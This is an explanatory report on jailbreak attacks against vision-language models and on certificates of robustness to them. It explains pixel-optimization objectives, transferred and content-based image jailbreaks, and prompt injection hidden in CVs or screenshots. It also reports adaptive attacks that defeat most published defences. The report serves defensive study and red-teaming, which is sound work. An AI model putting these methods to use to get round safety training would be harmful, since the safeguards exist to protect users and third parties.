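# Certifying the robustness of vision-language models to jailbreaks

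## What a vision-language model is, and what attacks and certificates each show

A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image and text as input and writes text in reply. People use VLMs to read documents, answer questions about photographs and operate software from screenshots. Developers train them to refuse certain requests, such as requests for instructions to build a weapon. A jailbreak is an input that makes the model produce content it was trained to refuse, and an attacker targeting a VLM can use the image as well as the text.

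Testers usually measure a model's robustness to jailbreaks by trying to jailbreak it. A smaller line of research specifies a set of changes that an attacker may make to an input and looks for a proof, called a certificate, that none of them alters the outcome.

### From pixels to a reply

A language model turns each token, a short piece of text, into a list of numbers called an embedding. Images must be converted into the same form. *LRCP* (2026), a paper on making VLMs more efficient, describes most current VLMs as doing this with an image encoder, a projector and a language model.

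The encoder cuts the image into square patches and computes a list of numbers, or features, that describes them. Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, compared several designs on images of 224 by 224 pixels with patches of 14 by 14. That makes 16 rows of 16 patches, so the language model receives 256 visual tokens. At 448 by 448 pixels it receives 1,024. The projector converts the features into vectors of the same length as word embeddings. In LLaVA, the early open VLM of *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), this step is a single matrix multiplication:

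$$Z_v = g(X_v), \qquad H_v = W Z_v$$

Here $X_v$ is the image, $g$ the encoder, $Z_v$ the features, $W$ a matrix learned in training and $H_v$ the sequence of visual tokens. The language model then takes the visual tokens $H_v$ and the text tokens $H_t$ together and writes its reply one token at a time. The probability of a whole reply $Y = (y_1, \dots, y_L)$ is a product over its tokens:

$$p(Y \mid H_v, H_t) = \prod_{j=1}^{L} p(y_j \mid H_v, H_t, y_1, \dots, y_{j-1})$$

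Systems often draw each token at random according to these probabilities, so the same image and question can produce a refusal on one run and an answer on the next. Attackers like images because pixel values vary almost continuously. Anyone who holds the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) can use the formula to calculate how to nudge each pixel value so that a chosen reply becomes more likely. Typed text can't be nudged this way, because an attacker can only replace one token with another.

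The three parts usually begin training at different times. Alibaba's Qwen Team built Qwen3-VL, an open model family, from an existing encoder and language model (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). The team first trained only the projector, a two-layer network, on about 67 billion tokens, then trained all three parts together on roughly 2.1 trillion more.

Some recent models depart from the pattern. Kimi K3's developers trained its encoder from scratch alongside the language model, as Brown and colleagues note. Gemma 4 12B Unified has no image encoder and instead uses a light projection to turn raw pixels into visual tokens, each covering 48 by 48 pixels, according to *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026). An attacker can change pixels in any of these designs, so a guarantee stated in pixels makes sense for all of them, but one stated in encoder features makes sense only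 for models with an encoder.

### Why refusals may not carry over to images

For older open VLMs, developers did nearly all the refusal training on the language model, using text, before attaching an image encoder. The later image training contained few harmful examples. In practice, the refusals these models had learned from text mostly did not apply to images.

Xu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models*, collected 20,531 images of harmful content such as guns, knives, blood and pornography, and had a model write a caption for each. They then asked three VLMs to describe the harmful content, once from the caption and once from the image. Qwen-VL-Chat withheld a toxic answer for 86.9% of the gun captions and 5.7% of the gun images. For LLaVA-1.6 the figures were 51.9% and 2.0%. Describing a picture of a knife does little harm,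 so the percentages mean little on their own, but the difference between captions and images is hard to dismiss. Each VLM did about as well on captions as its underlying language model did alone, so the image training had not erased the text refusals.

Their explanation concerns the hidden states, the intermediate vectors that a model computes layer by layer. Refusals of harmful text arise in particular layers and depend on the hidden states of the harmful words. When the team blocked attention to those words in just those layers, refusals fell the most. An image with the same meaning as a caption produces different hidden states there, so it doesn't trigger the refusal. In *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap*, Yang, Stice and colleagues (2025) found a related pattern in which models gave unsafe replies more often the further their image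 embeddings lay from their text embeddings (a correlation of 0.71). That correlation is weak evidence because it covers only a handful of older open models. They also added a training term that pulled the two kinds of embedding together, which cut the rate of unsafe replies by up to 16.3% and is better evidence for the link.

Newer models behave differently, at least when the harmful request is in the text. In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested ten VLMs on 472 harmful intents, using many combinations of image and text. When the harmful request was typed out, five of the ten refused more than 90% of the time whatever the image was. The older Qwen2.5-VL-7B's refusal rate still fell from 90.7% with no image to 76.9% with a harmful one. The gap was larger when the text was a neutral request to list the steps of the activity in the picture,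 so that only the picture was harmful. Refusal rates then ranged from 10% to 93% depending on the model. When the picture showed the harmful request as written words, they ranged from 62% to 100%. Refusal seems to depend much more on the text the model can recover from the image than on what the image depicts.

The same team also looked for individual neurons that drive refusal. They found 48 to 130 per model for text, and switching those off lowered refusal by 9 to 33 percentage points. They found at most nine when they repeated the search with harmful images.

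When a vision-language model judges a dangerous image safe, it can usually still perceive the hazard. In *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost*, Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues (2026) tested models' safety judgements, with no attacker involved, on pairs of images that differ in one small region, such as a detergent pod on a child's saucer. In 61 of the 78 cases where a model judged the dangerous image safe, it correctly answered a direct question about the hazard.

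### Jailbreaks, misread images and planted instructions

The US standards institute NIST publishes a taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). The taxonomy defines a jailbreak as an attack in which the system's own user tries to get round restrictions on the model's output. The attack succeeds if the model gives a harmful reply.

Making a model misread an image is a different aim, even where the technique is the same. Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, write the two as separate optimization problems. To cause a misreading, the attacker looks for the change $\delta$ that takes the model's output furthest from the true answer. To cause a jailbreak, the attacker looks for the change that makes harmful content most likely:

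$$\max_{\delta} \; P\big(\text{harmful content appears in } F(X + \delta)\big)$$

where $F$ is the model and $X$ the original input. A stop sign that a model reads as a speed limit has a correct label to compare with. A jailbreak has none, so some person or model, the judge, has to decide whether the reply is harmful. Every measured success rate inherits the judge's mistakes, and so does every certificate about harm.

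Prompt injection involves a third party. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden an instruction to approve it. The recruiter is the victim, and the model's reply may contain nothing that anyone would train it to refuse. The instruction could also appear in a screenshot or photograph. The NIST taxonomy uses the term more broadly, calling this kind of injection "indirect" and also allowing for injection by the user. In a proof, the judge must check for harmful content if the attack is a jailbreak, and for obedience to the wrong party if it is a prompt injection.

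### Threat models and two ways to measure a change

A robustness claim is meaningful only relative to a threat model, a statement of what the attacker knows and what they may change.

Vassilev and colleagues classify attackers by what they know about the system. White-box attackers know everything about it, black-box attackers can at most send inputs and see the outputs, and gray-box attackers fall in between. Outsiders rarely have white-box access to a commercial model, but testers assume it to find the worst case. The strictest version of this test is the adaptive attack, whose designer knows both the model and its defence and builds the attack to defeat that defence.

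What the attacker may change is usually a matter of distance. The threat model sets a perturbation budget $\epsilon$ and allows every change $\delta$ whose size, $\lVert \delta \rVert$, is at most $\epsilon$. The two common measures of size are L2, the square root of the summed squared pixel changes, and L-infinity, the largest change to any one pixel value. Take a grey image of three pixels with the values 100, 150 and 200, on the usual scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white):

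| Changed image | Change to each pixel | L2 distance | L-infinity distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 103, 146, 200 | +3, −4, 0 | √(9 + 16) = 5 | 4 |
| 104, 154, 204 | +4, +4, +4 | √48 ≈ 6.9 | 4 |
| 106, 150, 200 | +6, 0, 0 | 6 | 6 |

An L-infinity budget of 4 allows only the first two images, while an L2 budget of 6 allows only the first and last. An attacker can change every pixel slightly under the L-infinity budget, or concentrate the change in a few pixels under the L2 budget.

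The L-infinity and L2 distances can differ greatly for the same change to a real image. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, three per pixel. If an attacker shifts every value by 4 steps out of 255, then on a scale from 0 to 1 the L-infinity distance is 4/255, or about 0.016, and the L2 distance is about 6.1. A reader can therefore learn very little from the size of a budget without knowing the distance, the scale and the image size.

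Text needs a different measure, such as the number of tokens the attacker may add or replace. Both image distances suit only small changes to a given picture. If an attacker replaces a holiday photograph with a page of written instructions, most pixels change by a large amount, so the change exceeds any small budget.

### What an attack proves and what a certificate proves

Fix one model, one harmful request, one image and one budget. Let $S$ be the set of all changes within the budget, and let $h(\delta)$ be the judge's harm score, from 0 to 1, for the model's reply after the change $\delta$. (If replies are random, $h$ can be the probability of a harmful one.) Say that a score of 0.5 or more counts as harmful. The quantity of interest is the worst case:

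$$M = \max_{\delta \in S} h(\delta)$$

An attack is a search through $S$. It ends with some particular change $\delta'$, whose score cannot exceed the maximum. A certificate is an argument about all of $S$ at once, and it yields a number $U$ that the maximum cannot exceed. Together:

$$h(\delta') \;\le\; M \;\le\; U$$

If the attack reaches 0.5, it shows that the model is not robust, because one harmful reply is enough. If it stays below, $M$ could still be anything from the best score found up to 1, because $S$ can be too large to search completely. In the three-pixel image, an L-infinity budget of 4 whole steps leaves nine possible values for each pixel, so there are $9^3 = 729$ images, and a tester could try them all. In the colour image there are $9^{150{,}528}$, which has more than 143,000 digits. Attackers do not search blindly, so a good attack that fails is some evidence of robustness.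 But the search may have got stuck, and a better one may succeed.

Any one input ends up in one of three states. The scores below are invented for illustration:

| Outcome | Best score an attack found | Proven upper limit $U$ | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken | 0.7 | 0.9 | A harmful reply exists within the budget |
| Certified | 0.2 | 0.4 | No change within the budget gives a harmful reply |
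| Undecided | 0.3 | 0.8 | Neither side has settled the question |

An undecided input may be safe, but the proof method is too crude to show it, or a better attack might break it. Over a whole test set, attacks give only a lower bound on the number of inputs that some attacker could break, and certificates add an upper bound. Suppose that out of 100 inputs, attacks break 30, certificates cover 45 and 25 stay undecided. The number that some attacker could break is then between 30 and 55.

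A certificate covers every change in $S$, including those that an adaptive white-box attacker would find, so it holds regardless of the attacker's skill or knowledge. It does not cover changes outside $S$, so an input with a certificate at 4 steps may break at 5. It also applies only to the exact system that was certified. Randomized smoothing, the main method for large models, runs a model on many noisy copies of an input and decides by vote, so its guarantee holds for that voting procedure and not for the original model run once. Because the method relies on sampling, the guarantee also has a small stated probability of being wrong.

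### A short history

The field began with image classifiers, models that assign a label to a picture. In 2013, as Vassilev and colleagues recount, Christian Szegedy's and Battista Biggio's groups independently showed how to compute small changes to an input that make a classifier err. Szegedy's group named the altered inputs adversarial examples. Researchers then proposed many defences, but the only evidence for most of them was that existing attacks failed. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner tested nine recent defences and broke six completely and one partially. Most had only made adversarial examples harder to find, by disrupting the calculation attackers use to decide how to change each pixel. That result made proofs more attractive, and in 2019 Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved a tight L2 guarantee for randomized smoothing and applied the method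 to classifiers of full-sized photographs. In 2023 groups led by Carlini and by Xiangyu Qi used the same kind of attack on VLMs built on safety-trained language models. They optimized the pixels of an image until the VLMs wrote the kind of text that the safety training was supposed to prevent.

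## How images are used to break a model's refusals

The image attacks of 2023 changed pixel values. Attackers can also write or draw a request into the picture, or reword the text that goes with it. A certificate covers every input within a finite budget of a reference input, the unaltered image or text from which the distance starts. If an attack has no reference input, or no limit on the change, the certificate does not apply to it. On that basis the published attacks fall into four families:

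| Family | What the attacker changes | Reference input | Finite budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimized pixel changes | Pixel values, calculated from the target model's own weights | Usually a given picture, sometimes random noise | In the bounded versions |
| Transferred pixel changes | Pixel values, calculated on other models | Same as above | In the bounded versions |
| Content-based attacks | What the image shows | None | None |
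| Joint changes | The image and the wording of the request | An image and a text | Only if both changes have a limit |

Surveys tend to sort attacks differently. Jain and colleagues group them by the attacker's goal. *Securing Vision-Language Models with a Robust Encoder Against Jailbreak and Adversarial Attacks* (Hossain and Imteaj, 2024) separates attacks that calculate pixel changes from attacks that generate an image around harmful content, which is close to the distinction that matters for certificates.

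### Pixel changes calculated from the model's own weights

An attacker would like to maximize the probability of a harmful reply, but cannot calculate it directly, because a judge has to read the finished reply. The usual substitute is a list of target texts $Y_1, \dots, Y_m$. The attacker looks for the pixel change that makes the model most likely to write them:

$$\max_{\delta} \; \sum_{i=1}^{m} \log p(Y_i \mid X + \delta, T_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon$$

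Here $X$ is the reference image, $T_i$ the text that accompanies it (if any) and $\epsilon$ the budget. An attacker with white-box access adjusts all the pixel values in small steps to raise the sum. In the unbounded version, there is no distance limit, and pixel values only have to stay between 0 and 255.

Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, used 66 derogatory sentences as targets, with no accompanying text. Their bounded attacks started from a photograph of a panda and allowed each pixel value to move by 16, 32 or 64 steps out of 255. Their unbounded attack started from random noise. They then paired each finished image with 40 harmful instructions, drew ten replies to each from MiniGPT-4, an early open VLM, and read the replies themselves. The table gives the percentage of harmful replies by type of instruction:

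| Image | Identity attacks | Disinformation | Violence and crime | Hostility to humanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless picture | 26.2 | 48.9 | 50.1 | 20.0 |
| Budget 16/255 | 61.5 | 58.9 | 80.0 | 50.0 |
| Budget 32/255 | 70.0 | 74.4 | 87.3 | 73.3 |
| Budget 64/255 | 77.7 | 84.4 | 81.3 | 53.3 |
| Unbounded | 78.5 | 91.1 | 84.0 | 63.3 |

The target sentences contained no instructions for crimes, yet the same image made the model more likely to give them. The attack accounts for only part of the 80% compliance rate, since MiniGPT-4 already complied with half of the requests when given a harmless picture.

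In the two right-hand columns, the measured success rate falls when the budget grows from 32/255 to 64/255. The worst-case success rate cannot fall, because the larger budget allows every image that the smaller one does. Part of the drop may be sampling noise. The rest must come from the search, which optimized for 66 sentences rather than these instructions and did not find the best image available, so the measured rate understates the worst case. *Benign-to-Toxic Jailbreaking* (2025) reports the same pattern on two other early models, LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP. Success generally rose up to 64/255 and then dipped slightly at 255/255, where every image is allowed.

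In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023), Carlini's group started from random images, set no tight limit on the changes, and measured how far each image had moved by the time the attack worked. The attack worked every time on all four model versions they tried. The average L2 distance ranged from 0.86 for LLaVA to 3.91 for LLaMA Adapter. These distances are not comparable with the figures for the panda, which are L-infinity budgets. The targets were short toxic phrases, an easier goal than a page of usable instructions. Distances like these still limit what can be certified, because if an attack breaks a model at some distance from an image, no valid certificate for that model and image can have a radius that large. A smoothed system built around the same model could still have a certificate with that radius.

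More recent attacks succeed more often, at least on older open models. *Seeing No Evil* (2026) reports a 92% success rate on Qwen-VL, up from 61% with a baseline attack. FIU (2026), the news service of Florida International University, reported that small pixel changes nearly doubled the number of harmful replies in tests on BLIP-2.

These optimized patterns can be fragile. In *Seeing No Evil*, ordinary JPEG compression cut the success rate from 92% to 6%, and shrinking the image by a tenth cut it to 10%. Random noise at a level of 0.02 made almost no difference, but at 0.05 success fell to 19%. However, those images had not been optimized to survive such changes, as an adaptive attacker's would be. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) tested captioning and question answering against an attacker who planned for noise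 by averaging over many noisy copies. Adding noise to the image still helped the defense a great deal, but they acknowledge that the benefit does not extend to a fully adaptive white-box attacker. Randomized smoothing builds on the observation that noise can disrupt attacks and tries to prove that a model is robust to them.

Qi and colleagues doubted that certificates would help against jailbreak images. They thought certification would take too much computation for models of this size. They also argued that most certification methods assume a fixed list of classes, while a VLM writes free text, and that a jailbreak image need not look innocent, so the small perturbation budgets that certificates assume "no longer apply".

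The objection about free text can be answered by having a judge classify each reply as harmful or harmless. The objection about small budgets is harder to answer. Small budgets come from attacks in which a person might notice the alteration. For example, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) studied attacks on what a model sees and used a default budget of 8/255. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and doesn't need to hide the alteration, so they can submit an image that looks like static. A small budget makes more sense for prompt injection, where an outsider plants an image that the victim may look at.

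### Images made on one model and used on another

Attackers without access to a commercial model's weights can optimize an image on open models and submit it to the closed one, hoping that the attack transfers. A certificate holds however the attacker found the image, so transfer raises no new mathematical problem. But how well attacks transfer affects how much a developer who keeps the weights secret has to worry about pixel attacks.

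The evidence looks contradictory unless one separates attacks that make a model misdescribe an image from attacks that make it give a harmful answer. An attacker who has the model's weights can easily cause a misdescription. Malik and colleagues almost always succeeded in forcing chosen captions out of LLaVA with its standard image encoder, CLIP, at perturbation budgets of 4/255 and 8/255. These attacks also transfer fairly well to other models. Jain and colleagues recount a 2023 experiment in which images optimized against open encoders made Google's Bard misdescribe pictures. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026) tested images meant to get a shopping agent past its price limits. Images optimized on a single open model succeeded against GPT-4o 13% to 16% of the time, and images optimized on several models succeeded 41% to 45% of the time. None of these attacks required the model to say anything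 it had been trained to refuse.

Early results for transferring images between models were much weaker when the goal was harmful answers. Qi and colleagues tested images made on one open model against others, using three models in all, and measured how often the replies were toxic. On the LLaVA version they tested, an image made on MiniGPT-4 raised the rate from 9.2% without an attack to 17.9%, while an image made on that LLaVA model itself raised it to 52.3%.

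Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues then tested transfer on a much larger scale, with more than 40 open VLMs, in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024). An image optimized against one model always jailbroke that model but had little or no effect on the others, even those that shared its encoder or language model. An image optimized against eight models together jailbroke all eight but none outside the group.

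In these experiments, jailbreak images transferred only between models that were nearly copies of each other. In one test, the target models differed from the attacked model only in having seen extra training data. Claude 3 Opus scored how harmful and useful the replies were. The image raised the targets' score from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the attacked model. Further training weakened the effect, and an image made after one pass through the training data had almost no effect after three. But an image made by attacking eight close relatives of a target together worked on most targets almost as well as it could. A company that lightly adapts a public model and keeps the result secret may therefore be more exposed than one that trains its own.

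Schaeffer and colleagues did not rule out transferable jailbreaks, and later papers report some. *Mosaic* (2026) reports successful image jailbreaks of commercial closed models, and *Jailbreak Connectivity* (2026) reports that images made with open models got past the safeguards of Gemini 3.1 Pro. These results don't invalidate the earlier failures to transfer. *Mosaic* also finds that success drops noticeably when the open model comes from a different family than the target, and its method spreads the optimization over several models to compensate.

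How well attack images transfer still varies widely with the target model. *FORCE* (2025) compared six ways of making transferable images. Success rates ran from 49% to 92% on LLaVA-1.6, InstructBLIP and Idefics3, but were only 2% on Llama-3.2 and 3% to 11% on Qwen2.5-VL. The high rates somewhat overstate the effect of the attacks, because weakly trained models often comply without any attack. The low rates suggest that transfer to better-trained models was still rare in 2025. The 2026 results, though, suggest that keeping a model's weights secret hinders attackers but doesn't guarantee protection.

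### Harm carried by what the image shows

A content-based attack puts the request in the visible content of an image, for instance as written words. It requires no access to the model's weights and no calculation of pixel changes. Tests by Li and colleagues showed that models refuse less reliably when the harmful content is in the image and the text is neutral.

*Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (2026) measured several such attacks on commercial and open models. One attack, which presents the request as an analogy riddle, succeeded in picture form 52.2% of the time on Gemini 3 Flash, 38.4% on Qwen3-VL-32B and 13.2% on GPT-5.2. The same riddles worked better as text on all three models, succeeding 67.9%, 62.3% and 24.5% of the time. Another attack, which disguises the request with a cipher, worked considerably better on Claude Haiku 4.5 as a picture than as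 text, and the picture version succeeded 40.9% of the time. These models are much newer than MiniGPT-4 or Qwen-VL, and the attacks worked without access to their weights.

No distance certificate covers this family of attacks, because the attacker did not alter an original picture and there is nothing to measure distance from. An L-infinity budget of 128/255 around an arbitrary mid-grey image would include every possible picture, but a proof over that set would have to show that the model's decision never changes. That is at least a sensible goal when the text states a harmful request in full, since the model should refuse it next to any picture. When the text only asks for the steps of the activity shown, the right decision depends on the picture, because the model should explain how to bake bread but refuse to explain how to build a bomb.

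The boundary between pixel changes and content is also less sharp than the table suggests. With a budget of 64/255, an attacker can make neighbouring pixels on a plain background differ by up to 128 levels, which is enough to write readable text. A certificate for that budget would have to cover some content-based attacks. The overlap is much smaller at the budgets where certificates are realistic.

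A defender can look for signs of manipulation instead of measuring distance. *The Great Contradiction Showdown* (Kao, Yu and colleagues, 2024) presents a detector that repeatedly splits an image at random into two regions and compares their entropy, a measure of how varied the pixel values are. Adding text or artificial elements to part of a picture tends to make the regions differ. The paper also proves a formula for how many splits are enough, given the share of the picture that the attacker altered. If that share is at least a tenth, 30 splits suffice for 95% confidence.

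This guarantee is unusual in needing no reference image, but its assumptions are demanding. The attacker must alter a large enough part of the picture, and the alteration must produce a difference in entropy. Kao and colleagues designed the detector mainly for two known sets of attacks and acknowledge that many techniques could evade it.

### Changing the text as well

In the experiments with optimized images, the harmful instruction usually stayed fixed while the image changed. Real users can change both. Jain and colleagues describe attacks that optimize image and text together, and report that coordinated changes outperform changes to either one alone. They write the threat model with a separate budget for each kind of input. With an image budget $\epsilon$ and a limit of $k$ changed tokens, the allowed set is:

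$$S = \{(\delta_{\text{image}}, \delta_{\text{text}}) : \lVert \delta_{\text{image}} \rVert \le \epsilon, \;\; \text{at most } k \text{ tokens changed}\}$$

This set has a reference input (the original image and text) and a finite budget, so a certificate is possible in principle. The certificate has to cover every combination of image and text changes, because a small image change and a small text change might jailbreak the model together even if neither does alone.

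In the attacks of 2023, text appeared harder to exploit than images. Qi and colleagues ran a text version of their attack on MiniGPT-4 with 32 freely chosen tokens, the same number that the model uses for an image. It needed about 12 times as much computation as the image attack and did worse in every category. For violence and crime, it produced fewer harmful replies (24.0%) than the harmless picture had (50.1%). One reason is that an attacker has far more possible images than texts to choose from. By their count, a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels can take about $10^{362{,}507}$ forms, while 32 tokens from a vocabulary of 10,000 words allow only $10^{128}$. Another reason is that an attacker can't improve text through small, gradual changes.

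Carlini's group checked whether text attacks fail because the models are robust or because the attacks are bad. They used brute force to find cases in GPT-2, an early language model, where a short text was known to produce a particular output. Then they ran two existing attacks on those cases. The better one solved 11.1% of them, and 30.6% when it could use ten times as many tokens. Low success rates for text attacks in that period were therefore weak evidence that the models were robust. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that optimized text jailbreaks later transferred to leading closed models, whereas their own image jailbreaks rarely transferred even from one open model to another.

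Some attacks combine several methods. Hossain and Imteaj describe HADES, which puts the harmful text into the image, adds a generated picture and then optimizes the pixels. A certificate could cover at most the last step, as a small change to a picture that is already harmful. Certificates for text have the same problem. A limit of a few tokens covers an inserted string or a handful of substitutions, but a user who rewrites the whole request as a story exceeds that limit without any optimization.

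## How attack tests are run and what their success rates mean

Testers compare models or defences by their attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains an answer that a judge considers harmful. Two teams can measure very different rates on the same model because each step of the test involves choices that affect the rate.

### From a harmful request to a success rate

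A tester starts by collecting harmful requests and images to go with them. *OmniSafeBench-MM* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) automated this step. GPT-4o wrote requests on a list of dangerous topics, phrased as questions, commands or statements. A language model then picked out the dangerous keywords in them, and an image generator produced a photo-like picture of each keyword.

Next, the tester chooses the attacks. Of the 65 peer-reviewed studies of attacks on multimodal models that Jain and colleagues tabulated, 36 assumed black-box access, 16 white-box and 4 gray-box, while 9 mixed several levels. Most of the studies therefore tested what an attacker can do without access to the model's internals, which may be well short of the worst case. For pixel attacks, the tester also needs starting images, target texts and budgets for how much the pixels may change. In *Diagnosing and Repairing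 Unsafe Channels in Vision-Language Models via Causal Discovery*, Fu, Lou and colleagues (2026) started from 110 photographs and used 831 harmful instructions from two public collections as jailbreak targets. They ran the attacks at budgets of 16/255, 32/255 and 64/255 and with no limit.

A model's replies are often random, so the reported success rate depends on how many replies the tester draws and how the tester counts them. Suppose an attack succeeds on 10% of tries and the tries are independent. The probability of at least one success in ten tries is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65%. A tester who draws ten replies per request would therefore report 10% when counting individual replies, but 65% when counting the requests for which at least one reply was a success.

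The judge labels each reply. With $J(r_i) = 1$ if the judge calls reply $r_i$ harmful and 0 otherwise, the attack success rate over $N$ replies is:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} J(r_i)$$

Judges vary a lot in what they measure. Malik and colleagues used Detoxify, a small classifier that scores text for insults, threats, obscenity and the like, and counted any score above 0.5 as toxic. Such a judge could pass polite, accurate instructions for a crime as harmless. Fu and colleagues used a 13-billion-parameter language model from HarmBench, a standard test of harmful requests. In *Fully Unleashing the Multimodal Attacker* (2026), GPT-4o rated replies from 1 to 5. An attack succeeded if the reply was rated 4 or more and, where the system included a guard model, the attack got past that too. GPT-4o was also one of the three models under attack, so a blind spot in GPT-4o could affect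 both its reply and its rating of that reply.

A yes-or-no label also doesn't distinguish a vague paragraph from a working recipe. Jia and colleagues therefore score each reply on how serious the harm is, how closely it follows what the user wanted, and how much detail it gives. These scores make it easier to spot rare but very harmful replies, which an average can hide.

An attack success rate needs to be reported with measures of usefulness, because a model that refuses everything has a success rate of zero. Testers usually report accuracy on ordinary image questions. Better reports also include the rate of needless refusals, preferably on harmless requests that sound dangerous, since those are the ones an overcautious model refuses. In tests of 18 models, Jia and colleagues found that some defences substantially reduced harm but made the models less helpful, while others kept the models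 helpful but failed to stop some attacks.

### What the benchmarks contain

A benchmark fixes some of these choices so that results can be compared. Two of the most common for VLMs, MM-SafetyBench and JailBreakV-28K, date from 2024. MM-SafetyBench has 1,680 questions in 13 scenarios. Fu and colleagues describe three versions of its images: a generated picture of something harmful, harmful words on a blank background, and the words combined with the picture. *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the benchmark's size as 5,040, which matches three images per question. JailBreakV-28K has 28,000 test cases covering 16 safety policies. Some pair images with jailbreak texts that worked on language models, and others carry the attack in the image itself.

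The counts below come from a comparison by Jia and colleagues. The last column groups the attacks into pixel, content-based and joint attacks.

| Benchmark | Harm categories | Attack methods | Defences tested | Attack families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-SafetyBench | 13 | 1 | 1 | Content-based |
| JailBreakV-28K | 16 | 5 | 0 | Content-based, plus text jailbreaks paired with images |
| OmniSafeBench-MM | 50 | 13 | 15 | Pixel (direct and transferred), content-based and joint |

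The two older benchmarks lack pixel attacks computed on the model under test. No fixed set of images can provide them, because an image made before the tester picked a model can at best be a transferred attack, and transfer between models is unreliable. OmniSafeBench-MM avoids this problem by supplying code that runs the attacks, as well as stored examples.

In tests by Fu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL without any defence gave harmful answers to 20.0% of the JailBreakV cases and 36.3% of the MM-SafetyBench cases. Under a pixel attack with a budget of 16/255, the rate was 69.7%. The three figures aren't strictly comparable because the requests differed, but a developer who saw only the first two would think the model was much safer.

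Newer collections include *PHANTOM* (2026), a large dataset of multimodal attacks, and *MMJailBench* (2026), a benchmark meant to separate the factors behind a successful jailbreak. A larger collection can cover more known attacks, but it can't include attacks designed later for a particular defence. Even a toolbox with 13 attacks and 15 defences may not contain the best attack on each defence.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

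Judges sometimes miss harmful replies and sometimes flag harmless ones. A tester who knows how often each mistake happens can use a little algebra to get a better estimate of the true success rate.

Let $p$ be the true share of harmful replies, $s$ the share of harmful replies that the judge catches, and $f$ the share of harmless replies that it wrongly flags. The judge's flags are a mixture of correct and false ones, so the reported rate $q$ is:

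$$q = s\,p + f\,(1 - p), \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad p = \frac{q - f}{s - f}$$

Suppose a judge reports 12% success, catches 90% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. Then:

$$p = \frac{0.12 - 0.05}{0.90 - 0.05} \approx 0.082$$

The true success rate is about 8%, a third lower than the reported 12%. Out of 1,000 replies, about 82 are harmful, and the judge flags 74 of them. It also wrongly flags 46 of the 918 harmless replies, for a total of 120. This 5% error rate accounts for more than a third of the reported successes because harmless replies outnumber harmful ones by eleven to one.

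False flags also make defences look less effective than they are. Suppose the same judge reports an attack success rate of 40% before a defence and 12% after it, a cut of 70%. The corrected rates are 41% and 8%, a cut of 80%. Missed harm lowers the reported rate. A judge with no false flags that catches only half of the harmful replies would report 12% when the true rate is 24%.

The correction depends on accurate estimates of the two error rates, and to get them someone has to label a sample of replies by hand. If a judge wrongly flags 10 out of 200 harmless replies, the best estimate of $f$ is 5%, but a 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.7% to 9%. Putting those two limits into the formula gives a true rate of about 4% to 11% in the example, before allowing for uncertainty in $s$ or $q$. The formula can also return a negative number, for instance if the judge's rate is 4% and the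 estimate of $f$ is 5%. That usually means that the sample was too small or that the judge behaves differently on the test replies than on the labeled sample.

The second possibility is more serious. The formula assumes that the judge makes mistakes at the same rate on the test as on the labelled sample. An attack can break that assumption, especially if it searches for inputs that earn a high score from the judge. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) warn that automated judges are also machine-learning models, so an optimizer can find replies that fool them without being harmful. They therefore checked all their successful attacks by hand. A tester who uses a judge's published error rates, measured on ordinary replies, can't be sure that they hold for replies to an optimized attack.

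### Why a defence must face adaptive attacks

Even a perfect judge can only label the replies an attack produced, so it can't show whether a failed attack was just weak. This matters most when testing defences, because it is easy to block a known attack but much harder to block an attacker who knows about the defence.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested this on 12 published text-only defences for language models. Two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, mainly target jailbreaks, and most of the others target prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, either on a fixed list of known attacks or against a generic optimizer not adapted to the defence.

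The team built attacks that run in a loop. A program proposes candidate texts, tries them on the defended system, scores the results and uses the scores to propose better candidates. In one version, a language model suggests the candidates, and reinforcement learning updates its weights as it goes. In another, a genetic algorithm keeps the best candidates and has a language model vary them. The team also ran an online competition with more than 500 human participants. For each defence they picked the attack that seemed most likely to work. Success rose above 90% for most of the defences:

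| Defence | How it works | Success of an adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds a protective prompt, optimized against known attacks | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to ignore injected instructions | 96% |
| PIGuard | Screens inputs with a separate classifier | 71% |
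| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares its actions | 95% |

On a fixed set of attacks, Prompt Sandwiching had allowed as little as 1% and MetaSecAlign 2%.

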